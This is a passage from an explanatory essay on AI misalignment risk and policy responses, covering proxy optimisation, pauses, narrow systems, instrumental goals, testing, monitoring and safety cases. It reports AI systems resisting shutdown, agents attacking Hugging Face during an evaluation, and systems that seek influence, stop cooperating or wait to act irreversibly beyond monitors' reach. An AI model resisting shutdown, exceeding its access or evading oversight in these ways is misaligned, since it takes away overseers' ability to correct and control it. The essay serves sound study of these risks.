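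Christiano described a larger version of this problem in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning is good at improving what people can measure, so he expected measurable results to improve faster than the things people care about. For example, it's easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel well informed than to inform them. As AI takes over more of the economy, the measurements could keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct what is going wrong.

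No system in this scenario needs a secret plan, and the problem may never show up in a single serious action. An audit for hidden objectives might find nothing, because each system is doing what its developers rewarded. Christiano's essay also describes a second, more sudden failure, in which some systems learn to seek influence and eventually stop cooperating. Unlike the first, this failure depends on something like a misaligned goal, so the objections about whether training produces such goals apply to it.

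### What should developers and governments do?

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. This is reasonable if misaligned goals are very likely, no test can reveal them in time and humanity couldn't recover from the first failure. If tests fail only because current tools are poor, the same reasoning supports a pause until the tools improve. A halt would also prevent many harms that don't involve misaligned goals, but people would have to give up or postpone the benefits of more capable AI. It would also have to cover everyone, and Bales and colleagues think that, without a global organisation able to enforce a moratorium, attempts to stop AI development will probably be local and temporary.

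Drexler would instead avoid standing goals by using systems with narrow tasks and limited authority. This can work only if such goals aren't inevitable. Developers wouldn't have to identify a hidden goal if they had good reason to think there was none, but they would still need to check that the system hadn't acquired one in training.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) argues that people should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them. It uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is that some things become necessary once there is a certain end. Bricks don't have to become a house, but anyone who wants to build a house needs bricks or something like them. Similarly, if developers reward a system for long-range planning and then deploy it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire them even though nobody told it to. Other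 instrumental behaviour may arise by accident, when training, user requests and the system's environment combine in ways no one foresaw.

Fourie concludes that such goals aren't bugs, and that developers should shape a system's ends and surroundings to keep the goals within acceptable limits. This fits the case where Google DeepMind stopped a model from resisting shutdown by clarifying its priorities. However, a long task may require some resources without requiring theft, so developers can reasonably try to eliminate particular dangerous means even if they can't eliminate instrumental goals in general. Fourie also suggests shortening a system's planning horizon so that it has less need to preserve itself or accumulate resources, but this would make it less useful for the long projects that many customers want.

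Testing before release works only if a system reveals its dangerous tendencies in situations that developers can safely create. Testing worked well enough for OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a system can take its first serious action while it is being tested. Developers therefore have to contain a system before they know whether it is safe. Commercial incentives help, because a disaster would be bad for business, but Bales and colleagues note that even well-meaning developers may lack the tools to foresee one.

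Monitoring AI systems in use is meant to catch problems that appear only after release, while they are still small. It suits failures that people can still reverse, and it could help with flattery and misleading measurements if somebody checks what happens to users over months. It offers little protection against a system that waits for an opportunity to do something irreversible, or one that acts faster than people can respond.

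In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power already require something similar. The main advantage is that the developer bears the burden of proof, so ignorance about a system's goals counts against releasing it. A safety case also doesn't have to identify those goals. A developer could argue that a system has no access to anything dangerous, or that it isn't capable of serious harm even if its goals are bad. Such an argument would work whether goals are hidden facts or only useful descriptions, but it gets harder to make as systems become more capable and people give them more access. The developer would then need evidence about what the system would do with its power, and an independent reviewer would have to judge whether that evidence was good enough.
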